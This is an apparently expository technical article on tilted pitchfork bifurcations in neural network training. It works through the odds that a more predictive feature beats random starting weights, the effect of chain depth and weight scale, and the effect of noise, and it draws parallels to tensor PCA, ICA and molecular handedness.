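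This is a pitchfork, and to see which kind, look for unequal fixed points by writing a = m + d and b = m − d. Close to the threshold value λ_c, they occur at

λ ≈ λ_c − m² d² [6 − 2c(2 + c)/(2 − c)]

The bracket is positive whenever c is less than 1, so the unequal states exist at values of λ below the threshold, where the shared state is still stable. Because the unequal states are also unstable, the pitchfork is subcritical. The table lists the fixed points at several values of λ.

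| λ | Shared state | Unstable unequal state | Exclusive state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.77 and 0.77, stable | 0.94 and 0.24 | 0.95 and 0, stable |
| 0.10 | 0.75 and 0.75, stable | 0.90 and 0.43 | 0.93 and 0, stable |
| 0.156 | 0.72 and 0.72, threshold | merges with the shared state | 0.90 and 0, stable |
| 0.20 | 0.70 and 0.70, unstable | none | 0.88 and 0, stable |

If λ rises slowly past 0.156, the network jumps from weights of 0.72 on both features to 0.90 on one and zero on the other. Lowering λ does not bring the other feature back, because the exclusive state remains stable at every lower positive λ. If shape is slightly stronger, the shared state gives shape more weight and disappears a little before λ reaches 0.156, and the network jumps to using shape alone.

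The standard cubic equation describes this system only near the shared state. Its subcritical form has the right local behaviour but no exclusive states. Adding a term in x⁵, as in the UC San Diego notes, gives stable leaning states, but they exist only down to a fixed distance below the threshold. In this system, the exclusive states persist down to λ = 0. They are also stable for a different reason, which is that decay outweighs growth when a weight is small enough.

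At λ = 0 exactly, the exclusive state becomes a saddle, so the network still learns the second feature, but later. The second feature has a residual strength of 0.171, and its weight grows at the rate 0.171 b². A weight starting at 0.001 would take about 5,800 units of time to become large, compared with about 1,100 for the first feature.

Weight decay in practice is usually far below 0.156, so the shared state would normally be stable, but a network that starts from small weights may still never reach it. Suppose λ = 0.0005 and shape's weight starts at a = 0.001. Once the network has learned shape, colour's weight keeps growing only if it exceeds λ/0.171, or about 0.0029. If colour starts at 0.0009, its weight has reached 0.004 by then, and the network learns colour too, about 2,600 time units later. If colour starts at 0.0008, its weight has reached only 0.0018, and it shrinks to zero.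 The network learns both features only if colour's starting weight is more than about 87% of shape's. A population of such networks would therefore include some that rely on shape, some on colour and some on both.

### Pitchforks in other learning models

Other researchers have found pitchforks in learning systems, but the two branches are usually not two competing features. An early example comes from Hebbian networks, which learn without labels by strengthening connections between units that are active together. A single Hebbian unit learns the direction in which the inputs vary most, so several independent units would all learn the same direction. Leen (1990), in *Dynamics of Learning in Feature Discovery Networks*, added connections that discourage the units from responding alike and studied the effect of varying the coupling strength C.

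When C is large enough, the stable state has each unit tuned to a different direction. For two units it loses stability as C falls to C0 = 1/(v1 + v2), where v1 and v2 are the variances of the inputs along the two directions. Near that point, Leen reduced the whole network to one variable z, the amount by which the units mix the two directions:

dz/dt ∝ −(v1 + v2)(C − C0) z + z³

Leen calls this pitchfork supercritical because its side branches appear at values of C above C0. It is subcritical in the sense used here because those branches are unstable and surround a stable central state. The other pitchfork occurs at a lower value of C, where both units are tuned to the same direction. Leen's *Dynamics of Learning in Recurrent Feature-Discovery Networks* gives v1 < 3v2 as the condition for this second pitchfork to be supercritical, with two stable branches.

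On those stable branches, each unit responds to a mixture of the two directions. The branches are mirror images, but neither corresponds to choosing one direction and rejecting the other. When Leen raised the coupling and then lowered it again in numerical runs, the system showed hysteresis. If the connections between units adapt too slowly, the weights oscillate, which cannot happen under gradient flow on a fixed loss.

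Leen's remark about an earlier model by Peter Földiák is relevant to the tilt. The model had no term to make the coupling connections decay, which put it exactly at a bifurcation where the first nonlinear term in z has a very high power. Small imperfections in a physical version of the network could then add lower-order terms, which would determine where the equilibria lie.

*The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* shows that the one-variable reduction fails near a state where all the hidden units are identical. Exchanging such units leaves the output unchanged, and the loss near that state is flat in many directions at once. A weight penalty restores some curvature. With a penalty of 0.01, the threshold at which the state loses stability was about 0.01 times the number of hidden units, on a scale where 0 is a linear network and 1 is a fully nonlinear one. With more than about a hundred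 units, the threshold would exceed 1 and the bifurcation would not occur.

The closest published relative of the two-chain network is the two-feature model that Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, solved exactly. Each feature has a pair of weights, a and b, whose product is its weight in the output, and the features are uncorrelated. When a = b, training with weight decay λ gives

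da/dt = (s − λ)a − a³

This is exactly the standard pitchfork, with r = s − λ and no tilt. When λ falls below the feature's strength s, the zero state becomes unstable and two stable states appear at a = b = ±√(s − λ). These states differ only in the sign of both weights, so the product ab is s − λ in each and the network computes the same function. The features do not compete. If their strengths are 1.2 and 0.8, the network learns feature 1 when λ falls below 1.2 and adds feature 2 when λ falls below 0.8.

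Ersoy and colleagues also explain why a third layer of weights changes the result. With two layers, the curvatures of the penalised loss at zero are λ + s and λ − s, and the second is negative when λ is below s. With more layers, a small change to an unused chain alters the output only at third order or higher, so the curvature at zero is just λ. Zero therefore stays stable for any positive λ, and an unlearned feature cannot start growing from very small weights.

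They also considered unequal penalties on the two features. If the penalty on the stronger feature is three times as heavy, the network adopts that feature only when λ falls below 0.4, but still adopts the weaker one when λ falls below 0.8. Between these values, the lowest-loss network uses only the weaker feature, whatever the seed.

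## When a predictive advantage outweighs random starting weights

A basin boundary separates the starting weights that lead the network to use shape from those that lead it to use colour. To find what fraction of training runs falls on each side, we also need to know how the starting weights vary from seed to seed.

### The tilted pitchfork

In the tilted pitchfork equation, dx/dt = r x − x³ + h, the boundary is close to x = −h/r. Suppose that the starting lean follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation v, that r and h keep the same values throughout training, and that no noise acts after the start. A run then ends on the favoured branch if its starting lean is above −h/r. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, this is as likely as a start below +h/r, so

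P(feature 1) = Φ(h/(r v))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number lies less than z standard deviations above its mean.

With h = 0.05, r = 1 and v = 0.1, the boundary is half a standard deviation below zero, so the network chooses the more predictive feature with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. Halving v raises this to 84%, and v = 0.5 lowers it to 54%. A 99% chance requires h/r to be 2.33 times v. With r = 1 and v = 0.1, h would have to be 0.233, more than four times its value here.

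If the starting weights favour the more predictive feature by μ on average, μ adds to h/r, and the probability that a run ends with that feature becomes Φ((μ + h/r)/v). If untrained networks instead favour colour, the weaker feature, by 0.03 on average, this probability falls from 69% to 58%. If they favour colour by more than 0.05 on average, most runs end with colour.

Starting from smaller weights reduces v, but this may not help the better feature win as much as the formula suggests, because the formula holds h fixed and a network's training equations do not. A feature's weights grow at a rate that depends on their own size, so smaller starting weights also weaken the push from the feature's strength.

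### Two layers: the advantage compounds

Take a two-layer linear network in which feature k has one incoming weight a_k and one outgoing weight b_k. This describes the two-chain swan-and-bear network, and also the animal network with a single hidden unit. The seed sets each weight independently, from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε. While the weights are tiny the output is almost zero, and the training equations reduce to

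da_k/dt = s_k b_k

db_k/dt = s_k a_k

with time in units of τ. Adding the two equations shows that a_k + b_k grows as e^(s_k t), and subtracting them shows that a_k − b_k shrinks. Only the average of the two weights therefore matters after a short time. Call its starting value c_k, the starting amplitude of feature k. Its sign makes no difference, because two negative weights have a positive product. A correlation between the features makes no difference yet either, since it acts through the output.

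The stronger feature's weights reach a size of about 1 at t = ln(1/ε)/s1. By then the ratio of feature 1's weights to feature 2's has grown by a factor of

e^((s1 − s2)t) = ε^(−δ)

Feature 1 leads at that moment if this factor exceeds the head start that chance has given to feature 2, that is, if

δ ln(1/ε) > ln|c2/c1|

For δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the left-hand side is 0.69, the logarithm of 2, so shape can overcome a colour amplitude up to twice its own. If the starting weights are a thousand times smaller, shape can overcome a colour amplitude up to four times its own.

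The same random ratio appears in Zhang and colleagues' proof of Theorem 4, which gives the amount of the weaker feature that remains. They only need the ratio to be of order one, because they let ε go to zero while holding δ fixed. When the features are nearly equal and ε has a realistic value, the ratio often determines which one leads.

To get the probability, plot c1 and c2 as a point in a plane. Both are normal with the same standard deviation, so the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Feature 1 leads if the direction is closer to the horizontal axis than the lines of slope ±ε^(−δ). Those directions make up a fraction

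P(feature 1 leads) ≈ (2/π) arctan(ε^(−δ))

of the full circle. At δ = 0 the slope is 1 and the fraction is one half, as symmetry requires. For shape and colour, with δ = 0.1, it is 70% at ε = 0.001 and 84% at ε = 0.000001.

The logarithm of |c2/c1| has a standard deviation of π/2, or about 1.57, whatever ε is. This starting spread can be compared directly with the stronger feature's advantage, δ ln(1/ε). At δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the advantage is 0.69, less than half the spread. At the same ε, the advantage equals the spread when δ is about 0.23, and the stronger feature then leads in 87% of runs.

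For the more predictive feature to have a 99% chance of winning, ε^(−δ) must be about 64, which means a δ of about 0.6 at ε = 0.001 and 0.3 at ε = 0.000001. If δ is only 0.1, the starting weights have to be about 10⁻¹⁸, and if it is 0.01, about 10⁻¹⁸⁰. The limit theorems show that any advantage wins when the starting weights are small enough, but for nearly equal features the weights would have to be far smaller than any used in practice.

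The formula treats growth as exponential up to a size of 1 and uses the typical waiting time for every run. Correcting for these approximations would change the percentages by a point or two.

A lead can also be narrow. A lead is clear here if one feature's weights are at least three times the other's, which makes that feature count at least nine times as much in the output. At δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, shape has a clear lead in 37% of runs and colour in about 10%. In the remaining half or so, the network is learning both features together.

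With H hidden units, a feature's starting amplitude is the length of a vector of H random numbers. This reduces the spread of the log-ratio of the two features' starting amplitudes to about 1/√H, so with 100 units a δ of 0.1 is enough for feature 1 to lead in nearly every run. Large starting weights leave little time for the advantage to compound. In the one-unit formula, the probability that feature 1 leads falls to 50% as ε approaches 1, though the formula's assumptions also fail there.

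### Leading is not the same as excluding

In the two-chain network and the network with one hidden unit, the seed affects the path of training but not its final result. The 30% of runs in which colour leads at ε = 0.001 would therefore rely more on colour if training stopped early, but would still learn shape if it continued.

Even the order of learning is hard to predict when there are more than two features. Zhang and colleagues note that a linear network with D modes has one saddle for each way to choose r learned modes out of D. With ten modes, 45 saddles have two learned modes. They describe which saddles a network approaches during training as an open problem.

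One feature's early lead over the other can become permanent in chains of three or more weights if the features are redundant or training uses a little weight decay.

### Three or more weights: the scale cancels

For two redundant features with separate chains of L weights, the previous section found the basin boundary from the equation for the ratio of the weights. Feature 1 wins if

a1/a2 > (s2/s1)^(1/(L−2))

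where a1 and a2 are the starting values shared by all the weights in each chain. Suppose that the seed sets these two values as the sizes of two independent normal numbers with the same standard deviation. The argument about directions in a plane then applies again, with a different slope:

P(feature 1 wins) = (2/π) arctan((s1/s2)^(1/(L−2)))

The probability that the network chooses the more predictive feature does not depend on the starting scale ε, because multiplying every starting weight by the same number leaves a1/a2 unchanged and the boundary does not depend on ε. For δ = 0.1 and L = 3, this probability is 53% whether ε is 0.001 or one billionth.

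The table compares this with two layers. The entries for two weights give the chance that feature 1 leads. The entries for three and four weights give the chance that it wins permanently, assuming the features are redundant.

| δ | Two weights, ε = 10⁻³ | Two weights, ε = 10⁻⁶ | Three weights, any small ε | Four weights, any small ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52% | 54% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 84% | 53% | 52% |
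| 0.3 | 92% | 99% | 61% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 99% | over 99.9% | 76% | 64% |

With three weights (L = 3), the stronger feature would have to be about 64 times as strong as the weaker one (δ = 0.98) to have a 99% chance of being chosen. With four weights, it would have to be about 4,000 times as strong. When the features are nearly equal, the stronger one's probability of being chosen is close to 1/2 + δ/(π(L − 2)), so at L = 3 each percentage point of relative advantage adds about a third of a percentage point to its chances.

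The tilted pitchfork formula gives almost the same answer if we define the lean as the logarithm of a1/a2, as in the previous section. The lean has a standard deviation of 1.57, and for δ = 0.1 and L = 3 the boundary is at about −0.105. The formula then gives Φ(0.105/1.57), or 52.7%, compared with 53.3% from the arctangent. The answers differ because the logarithm of the ratio does not quite follow a normal distribution. Shrinking the starting weights does not raise this probability because it changes neither the boundary nor the standard deviation.

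### Why smaller starting weights help in only one of the two cases

The difference comes from how long a small weight takes to grow. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, give a formula for how long a small hidden unit in a two-layer network waits before it begins to affect the output. The formula depends on a number κ, which for a chain is the number of weights multiplied together. If the unit starts at size n, the wait is proportional to

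ln(1/n) if κ = 2

(n^(2−κ) − 1)/(κ − 2) if κ is greater than 2

and for a chain it is also inversely proportional to the feature's strength.

In this example, shape has strength 1 and colour has strength 0.9, but colour's random starting weight is twice as large as shape's. The table gives each feature's waiting time, leaving out a constant that is the same for both.

| Starting weights (shape, colour) | κ = 2: shape | κ = 2: colour | κ = 3: shape | κ = 3: colour |
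|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.002 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 999 | 554 |
| 0.000001, 0.000002 | 13.8 | 14.6 | about 1,000,000 | about 556,000 |

With two weights, the features tie at the larger scale and shape is ahead at the smaller one. With three weights, colour takes about 55% as long as shape at either scale.

When κ = 2, a weight takes the same time to grow from 0.000001 to 0.00001 as from 0.1 to 1. Starting from smaller weights adds more of these tenfold stages. In each stage, a feature with a 10% advantage grows 1.26 times as much as its rival. These gains multiply from stage to stage, while the random difference in starting weights affects the ratio between the two features only once, at the start.

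When κ = 3, each tenfold increase in a weight takes a tenth as long as the one before, so the first takes about 90% of the total growth time. If the less predictive feature starts with twice the weight, it gets through most of its growth time while the more predictive feature is still near its starting size. It then grows too quickly for the more predictive feature to catch up. Smaller starting weights lengthen the growth time but don't change the odds of either feature winning.

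A unit with many incoming weights also has to turn towards a useful direction. In Kunin and colleagues' equations, this takes a fixed time when κ = 2, a small part of a long wait. When κ is larger, the turning happens during the slow first stage, so both the starting direction and the starting size have a lasting influence. Kunin and colleagues proved that, for separate chains of two weights, their account agrees with gradient flow in the limit of small starting weights. This remains unproved for networks in general.

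The number of layers is therefore only a rough guide to κ. A two-layer network whose hidden units square their input has κ = 3 because the incoming weight counts twice, so it belongs with the three-weight chains.

Depth alone does not make the scale cancel either. Consider a linear network for the animal task with three layers and one hidden unit in each hidden layer. Both modes now pass through the same middle weight m, and the early equations are

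da_k/dt = s_k m b_k

db_k/dt = s_k m a_k

The middle weight m speeds up or slows down both modes by the same factor. If we rescale time so that it runs in proportion to m, the equations become those of the two-layer network, and the stronger mode again gains a factor of about ε^(−δ) over the weaker one by the time the weights are large. Smaller starting weights therefore help the stronger mode in this network, which fits Jacot and colleagues' theorem about how deep linear networks leave the all-zero saddle. The starting scale cancels, however, when each feature has three or more weights to itself.

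### When the weights in a chain start out different

The arctangent formula for longer chains also assumes that all the weights in a chain start at the same value. With ordinary random starts the values differ, and in half of all chains the product of the weights starts with the wrong sign. Such a chain shrinks until one weight passes through zero, then grows. Random starts would change the percentages, but ε would still drop out. If every starting weight is ten times smaller, a chain of three weights takes ten times as long to grow, whatever the mixture of signs and sizes, so two chains still finish in the same order.

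Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, proved a result of this kind for a simplified attention layer. Each of the layer's three heads can carry each of three features through four weights, two of which act through a function that flattens out at large values. The weights start as independent normal draws with standard deviation ε and are trained by gradient descent with a small fixed step. For almost every random draw, once ε is small enough, a single head ends up carrying each feature, and the other two heads' weights for that feature stay of order ε throughout training.

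The random starting weights, not ε, determine which head wins each feature. Each of the three heads has a one-third probability of winning a given feature, independently of the other features. The heads are equal routes for the same feature, so δ = 0 and the network learns every feature in full, with the seed affecting only which head stores it.

Which head carries a feature can matter later. Nguyen and colleagues trained the layer on two tasks that need different weights on one of the features. One task needs no weight on it, and the best joint solution gives it half the weight the other task needs. The head that carries this feature has a (2/3)², or 4/9, chance of carrying neither of the other two. In runs where it carries neither, deleting the head improves the task that needs no weight on the feature and harms the other.

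### Several hidden signals of different strength

The same rule appears in a statistics problem in which an algorithm has to find hidden directions in noisy data. In *Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions for multi-spiked tensor PCA*, Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024) studied observations that are tables of numbers with p indices (an ordinary matrix has p = 2). Each table contains several perpendicular hidden directions with different strengths λ, plus random noise. The algorithm starts with as many random trial directions as there are hidden directions and adjusts them after each observation, using every observation once.

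The overlap m_ij measures how closely trial direction j points along hidden direction i. For p of 3 or more, Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the first pair to match is, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows, the one with the largest starting value of

λ_i λ_j m_ij^(p−2)

among the pairs for which the power of the overlap is positive. The hidden direction and the trial direction in that pair then drop out of the contest, and the pair with the largest value among those that remain comes next. For a single trial direction choosing between two hidden ones, this is the rule for the chains, with p in place of L and the overlap in place of the starting weight.

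Here the number of dimensions N has the same role as the starting scale. In a million dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.001 with any given direction. When p is at least 3, adding dimensions shrinks all the overlaps together, which slows the search but doesn't change the odds of which hidden direction it finds. In the matrix case, if the strengths are far enough apart, each trial direction aligns with the hidden direction of matching rank. If the strengths are equal, the algorithm finds only the subspace that the hidden directions span, and the trial directions can end up at any angle within it, similar to the ring of equal solutions in the linear network with one hidden unit.

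Ben Arous and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the probability of exact matching when p is at least 3. The bound applies when all the starting overlaps are positive, and it rises with the ratio between successive strengths. At p = 3, a bound of 99% requires each strength to be about 2,000 times the next. This ratio is sufficient but may be much larger than necessary, since the arctangent formula for one trial direction and two hidden ones requires a ratio of only 64. Both ratios are far larger than the ratio between two nearly equal features, where the starting overlaps largely determine the match.

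### The boundary in independent component analysis

Independent component analysis separates mixed signals, such as several voices picked up by several microphones, by looking for directions in the data along which the values do not follow a normal distribution. In *Learnability and Competition in High-Dimensional Multi-Component ICA*, Genç, Demir and Doğan (2026) derived equations for an algorithm that learns several components at once and found a basin boundary for the two-component case.

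The data are first rescaled so that every direction has the same variance, so the variance carries no information about the components. The algorithm analysed in most detail uses fourth powers instead. A normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1 has an average fourth power of 3, so a component's strength S is defined as how far its average fourth power is from 3. The average fourth powers of the two components must be either both above 3 or both below it. Let Q1 and Q2 be the overlaps of the algorithm's first estimate with the stronger and the weaker component.

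Each overlap has a growth term proportional to S Q³. Two other effects shrink it. One keeps the estimate at a fixed length, and the other comes from the random variation in the data at each finite step. Both reduce Q1 and Q2 by the same proportion. If we divide each equation by its own overlap and subtract one from the other, these effects cancel, just as weight decay did for the chains, and leave

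d/dt ln(Q1/Q2) ∝ S1 Q1² − S2 Q2²

The estimate therefore moves towards the stronger component if

Q1/Q2 > √(S2/S1)

This is exactly the boundary for a chain of four weights. Genç and colleagues draw it as two crossed lines in the plane of the two overlaps, and the sign of each overlap makes no difference. Its position depends on the ratio of the strengths, not on the size of the overlaps.

In two of their simulations, all the overlaps started at 0.3. The strengths work out to 2 and 1.11 in the first, which puts the boundary at a ratio of 0.74, and 2 and 1.64 in the second, which puts it at 0.91. Both simulations started at a ratio of 1, on the stronger component's side of the boundary, and in both the first estimate learned the stronger component. If the starting overlaps were instead normally distributed and large enough to grow, the arctangent formula would give the stronger component only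 a 59% chance in the first case and 53% in the second.

The overlaps must start large enough to grow. With finite steps, a very small overlap Q shrinks to zero, because the shrinkage is proportional to Q and the growth to Q³. In Genç and colleagues' equations, a small overlap grows only if S Q² is more than about 7.5 times the learning rate. For a strength S of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001, the overlap must be above 0.06. A random direction in 200 dimensions has a typical overlap of 0.07, so many random starts would fall short. Reducing the starting overlaps doesn't change the odds between the two components until both overlaps are too small to grow.

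The algorithm can still recover the component that the first estimate does not settle on. It keeps its estimates at right angles to each other, so two estimates cannot settle on the same component. In the simulation with strengths of 2 and 1.11, both estimates at first moved towards the stronger component. Once the first had aligned with it, the second had to turn away towards the weaker one, which lengthened training. In further tests, the algorithm needed a smaller learning rate to recover all the components when an estimate's starting overlaps with the other components were larger relative to its overlap with its own main component.

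## Noise during training and slow passage through the bifurcation

The probabilities so far come from the random starting weights alone. Training usually goes on being random after that, because one batch of examples may happen to contain more polar bears than the next. The simplest way to model this is to add a random push of constant strength σ to the tilted pitchfork equation:

dx = (r x − x³ + h) dt + σ dW

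The term dW is white noise. In each short interval dt, the lean x receives an independent random kick drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ√dt, whatever the value of x.

### Noise while r stays fixed

While the lean is small, we can drop the cubic term. A kick then grows at rate r like any other displacement, and a kick that arrives at time s has had less time to grow than one at the start, so it counts e^(−rs) as much. Adding up all the kicks gives a normal random number with variance

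σ² ∫ e^(−2rs) ds = σ²/(2r)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. Noise therefore has the same effect as some extra spread in the starting lean. Berglund and Gentz (2000), in *Pathwise description of dynamic pitchfork bifurcations with additive noise*, derive this variance for any unstable state whose growth rate changes slowly, with a small correction. If the starting lean has standard deviation v, the probability that a run ends on the favoured branch becomes

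P(feature 1) = Φ((h/r)/√(v² + σ²/(2r)))

With h = 0.05, r = 1 and v = 0.1, noise of strength 0.1 lowers this probability from 69% to 66%. With no spread in the starting point (v = 0), the probability is 76% with the same noise.

Once a run has settled into a valley, noise can still carry it over the barrier into the other one. The typical wait is roughly e^(2H/σ²), where H is the height of the barrier. *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation* (Berglund and Gentz, 2001) uses this formula. In this example the barrier is 0.20 high from the colour side, so at σ = 0.1 the wait is about e⁴⁰, or 2 × 10¹⁷ units of time. At σ = 0.3 it takes only about 85 units to leave colour and nearly 800 to leave shape. At that noise level, a network would keep switching between the features, and the depth of the valleys would matter more than the starting point.

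### Letting r rise

In the chemical systems that Kondepudi and Prigogine studied, r starts below zero, where the balanced state is stable, and then rises past it. Suppose that it rises at a steady speed γ, so that r = γt and the bifurcation happens at t = 0. Without the cubic term, a displacement grows between times s and t by a factor of e^(γ(t² − s²)/2). A push at time s therefore counts in proportion to

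e^(−γs²/2)

This weight is largest at s = 0 and falls off on both sides. The system damps a push that arrives long before the bifurcation, and it amplifies a push that arrives long after the bifurcation less, because much of the growth has already happened.

The tilt pushes all the time with strength h, so its total contribution is

h ∫ e^(−γs²/2) ds = h √(2π/γ)

The kicks are independent, so their variances add:

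σ² ∫ e^(−γs²) ds = σ² √(π/γ)

Both integrals run over all times, on the assumption that the rise began long before t = 0. The standard deviation of the noise is the square root of its variance, σ(π/γ)^(1/4). Dividing the tilt's contribution by this gives √2 (h/σ)(π/γ)^(1/4), the number of standard deviations by which the tilt moves the average run towards feature 1. So

P(feature 1) = ½[1 + erf((h/σ)(π/γ)^(1/4))]

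where erf is the error function, related to the normal distribution by Φ(z) = ½[1 + erf(z/√2)]. Nené and colleagues use this expression for their simulated cells. The noise term also appears in a calculation by Jansons and Lythe, in *Stochastic calculus*, for the case without a tilt.

For h = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives these values:

| Speed γ | Contribution of the tilt | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of the favoured branch |
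|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 1.25 | 0.42 | 99.85% |

A slower passage increases the effect of the tilt relative to the noise. Near r = 0, the system neither damps nor amplifies a displacement much, and this neutral period lasts about 1/√γ. Over a time T, the steady push from the tilt adds up to hT, while random kicks partly cancel and add up to only about σ√T. The ratio is (h/σ)√T, which grows with the length of the neutral period.

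Slowing the passage improves the odds only gradually. Since T is proportional to 1/√γ, the ratio grows as the fourth root of 1/γ, so halving the tilt requires a passage sixteen times slower for the same odds. If the tilt is one tenth as strong as the noise, γ must be about 0.00004 to give a 99% chance of the favoured branch.

The linear calculation is reliable only if the lean stays small through the neutral period, which requires σ to be well below √γ and h to be well below γ^(3/4). Neither condition holds in the last row of the table, where γ = 0.01, σ equals √γ and h is above γ^(3/4). The conclusion still holds, because at that speed the system has time to follow the favoured state. When the second stable state appears, at r = 0.26, the favoured state has a lean of 0.58 and the noise spreads the runs by only about 0.08 around it, so hardly any of them are near the other side. The true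 percentage is probably higher than 99.85%.

A slow passage that begins at a negative value r₀ also greatly reduces the effect of the starting weights, because it multiplies the contribution of the starting lean by e^(−r₀²/(2γ)). For r₀ = −1 and γ = 0.1, this factor is 0.7%. In a network that went through such a passage, the seed could still affect the outcome through the order of the training examples, but hardly at all through the starting weights.

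### Molecular handedness and electronic circuits

The formula came from a question about the origin of life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and living things on Earth use almost only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids. Chemists had found model reactions that end up dominated by one form or the other, as in a pitchfork bifurcation. The weak force, one of the fundamental forces, gives mirror-image molecules very slightly different energies, but researchers generally considered this difference too small to influence which form would dominate.

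Kondepudi and Nelson (1985), in *Weak neutral currents and the origin of biomolecular chirality*, argued that the weak force's influence was large enough, and described a mechanism by which it could determine the dominant form over about 15,000 years. In a conference abstract, *Selection of Molecular Chirality by Extremely Weak Chiral Interactions*, Kondepudi put the probability of the favoured form at about 98% and noted that the mechanism does not depend on the details of the reactions. In the formula above, 98% means that (h/σ)(π/γ)^(1/4) is 1.45. If the tilt were a thousandth of the noise strength, γ would have to be below 10⁻¹² to reach that probability. Kondepudi and Nelson also cited calculations by Stephen Mason and George Tranter that the weak force favours the left-handed amino acids found in life. This agreement is suggestive, but the theory gives only probabilities, and there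 is only one history to compare them with.

Physicists have tested these odds on systems that can repeat the choice many times. Moss, Kondepudi and McClintock (1985), in *Branch selectivity at the bifurcation of a bistable system with external noise*, swept a control parameter through a bifurcation while adding noise and measured how the distribution of states changed over time. The effect of a small bias on the choice of branch agreed well with the theory. Hänggi, Moss and McClintock (1986) described an electronic circuit built for the purpose in *Branch selectivity at a pitchfork bifurcation in the presence of noise*. Its control parameter rose linearly in time, as r does here, and the bias was a small non-zero average in the noise voltage. They believed that theirs were the first such measurements on a physical system. Kondepudi, Moss and McClintock (1986) made further measurements on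 a noisy circuit in *Observation of symmetry breaking, state selection and sensitivity*, and these also agreed well with the theory.

White noise is an idealisation, since successive kicks in a real system are often correlated. In *Branch selection in the presence of coloured noise*, Kondepudi, Moss and McClintock (1986) used correlated kicks and found that how long the correlation lasted had little influence on the odds of selecting each branch. Jansons and Lythe reach a similar conclusion for the time at which a run settles on a side. They add that if a regular disturbance replaces the noise, only its average matters.

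### Simulations, and noise that takes sides

Nené and colleagues tested the formula's predictions by simulating 1,000 runs for each setting. With h = 0.05, they started r at −1 and raised it through the bifurcation at γ = 1. Stronger noise moved the share of runs on the favoured branch towards one half, a stronger tilt raised it, and a faster passage lowered it, all as the formula predicts. In most settings, raising r through the bifurcation also selected the favoured branch more often than starting from the same lean with r already fixed at 1. The formulas agree: for a start at balance they give 83% and 76% at σ = 0.1. (In these simulations r takes only one unit of time to reach zero from −1, so the slight starting lean towards the favoured side has not quite faded. Allowing for that raises 83% to about 86%.)

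They also started the system at r = 2, where both branches are stable, lowered r until only one state was left, then raised it again. When they lowered r far enough, about 80% of the runs ended on the favoured branch, whichever branch they had started on. The round trip effectively erased the earlier choice, and the odds of ending on each branch were close to those of a single passage. When the round trip was fast, the final branch depended more on the starting branch.

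The exception came when Nené and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with a truncated Lévy distribution, which produces large kicks much more often and has a long tail towards the favoured branch. Up to σ = 0.08, the results resembled those with normal noise. Above that, stronger noise made the favoured branch more likely, and its share approached 100%. In their explanation, a large kick can carry a run over the barrier to the favoured side, and as r rises the barrier becomes too high for the run to come back.

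The direction of the tail probably matters more here than the size of the kicks. Noise with a long tail on one side adds its own tilt, which grows with σ. In a network, this would correspond to rare batches that push hard towards one feature. If those batches favoured colour, the weaker feature, strong noise could make it win more often than expected from the tilt h alone.

### Delayed escape

When the features are exactly equal, there is no tilt. Without noise, the system then shows a bifurcation delay, staying near balance well after balance has become unstable. If r starts at −1 and the lean starts slightly above zero, the lean shrinks until r reaches zero, when it may be extremely small. It then grows at the same rates in reverse order, so it returns to its original size only when r reaches +1, however slowly r rises. An experimenter who raised r slowly and watched for the split would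 locate the bifurcation at r = 1 instead of r = 0.

Noise shortens the delay by preventing the lean from becoming extremely small. With noise, the lean becomes visible at about

r = √(2γ ln(1/σ))

which Jansons and Lythe quote from earlier work. Because of the logarithm, even very weak noise has a large effect. The web page *Effect of additive noise on bifurcation delay* illustrates this with simulated runs at γ = 0.02 that receive the same sequence of kicks at different strengths. According to the formula, the run leaves balance at r = 0.94 for σ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and at r = 0.58 for σ = 2 × 10⁻⁴. A millionfold increase in the noise cuts the delay by only about 40%.

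Berglund and Gentz proved that an individual run very probably stays close to balance until r is about √γ, leaves by the time r is a constant times √(γ ln(1/σ)), and then follows one of the two stable branches. They distinguish three regimes. If σ is above √γ, the noise dominates near the bifurcation and a delay is no longer meaningful. If σ is smaller than about e^(−K/γ), for some constant K, the run behaves as if there were no noise. Their theorem about leaving balance covers most of the range in between.

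In that middle range, the starting lean barely affects the outcome. Berglund and Gentz proved that the probability of ending on either branch is exponentially close to one half. For example, with γ = 0.01, σ = 0.01 and a lean of 0.1 towards shape at the start, r = −1, the probability of ending at shape exceeds one half by about 2 × 10⁻²², by the linear calculation. Under the same conditions, a tilt of only 0.001 would raise that probability to 72%.

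The choice also happens before it becomes visible. Jansons and Lythe calculated when the lean last crosses zero, after which its sign is final. Their result implies that half of all runs have made this last crossing by r = 0, and about 82% by r = √γ. At γ = 0.01 and σ = 0.01, √γ is 0.1, while the lean becomes visible only at about r = 0.3. Yang found that visible clusters can appear in a network long after the symmetric state has lost its stability. This may be a delay of the same kind, though other explanations are possible.

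A tilt changes this behaviour because the lean is then never exactly at balance. Berglund and Gentz assume perfect symmetry in their theorems, and they note that the noiseless system behaves very differently without it.

### Is this the noise of stochastic gradient descent?

The odds in the table apply to a neural network only if r rises through zero at constant tilt and the noise acts equally strongly on small and large leans. The training equations of the chain networks satisfy neither condition.

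In a chain of three or more weights, the factor R g^(L−2) makes the lean grow slowly at first, but it also multiplies the tilt. The slow growth resembles a slow rise in r, except that there is no neutral period in which r is near zero and a constant tilt can act. A longer stay near the all-zero saddle therefore does not improve the odds of the stronger feature.

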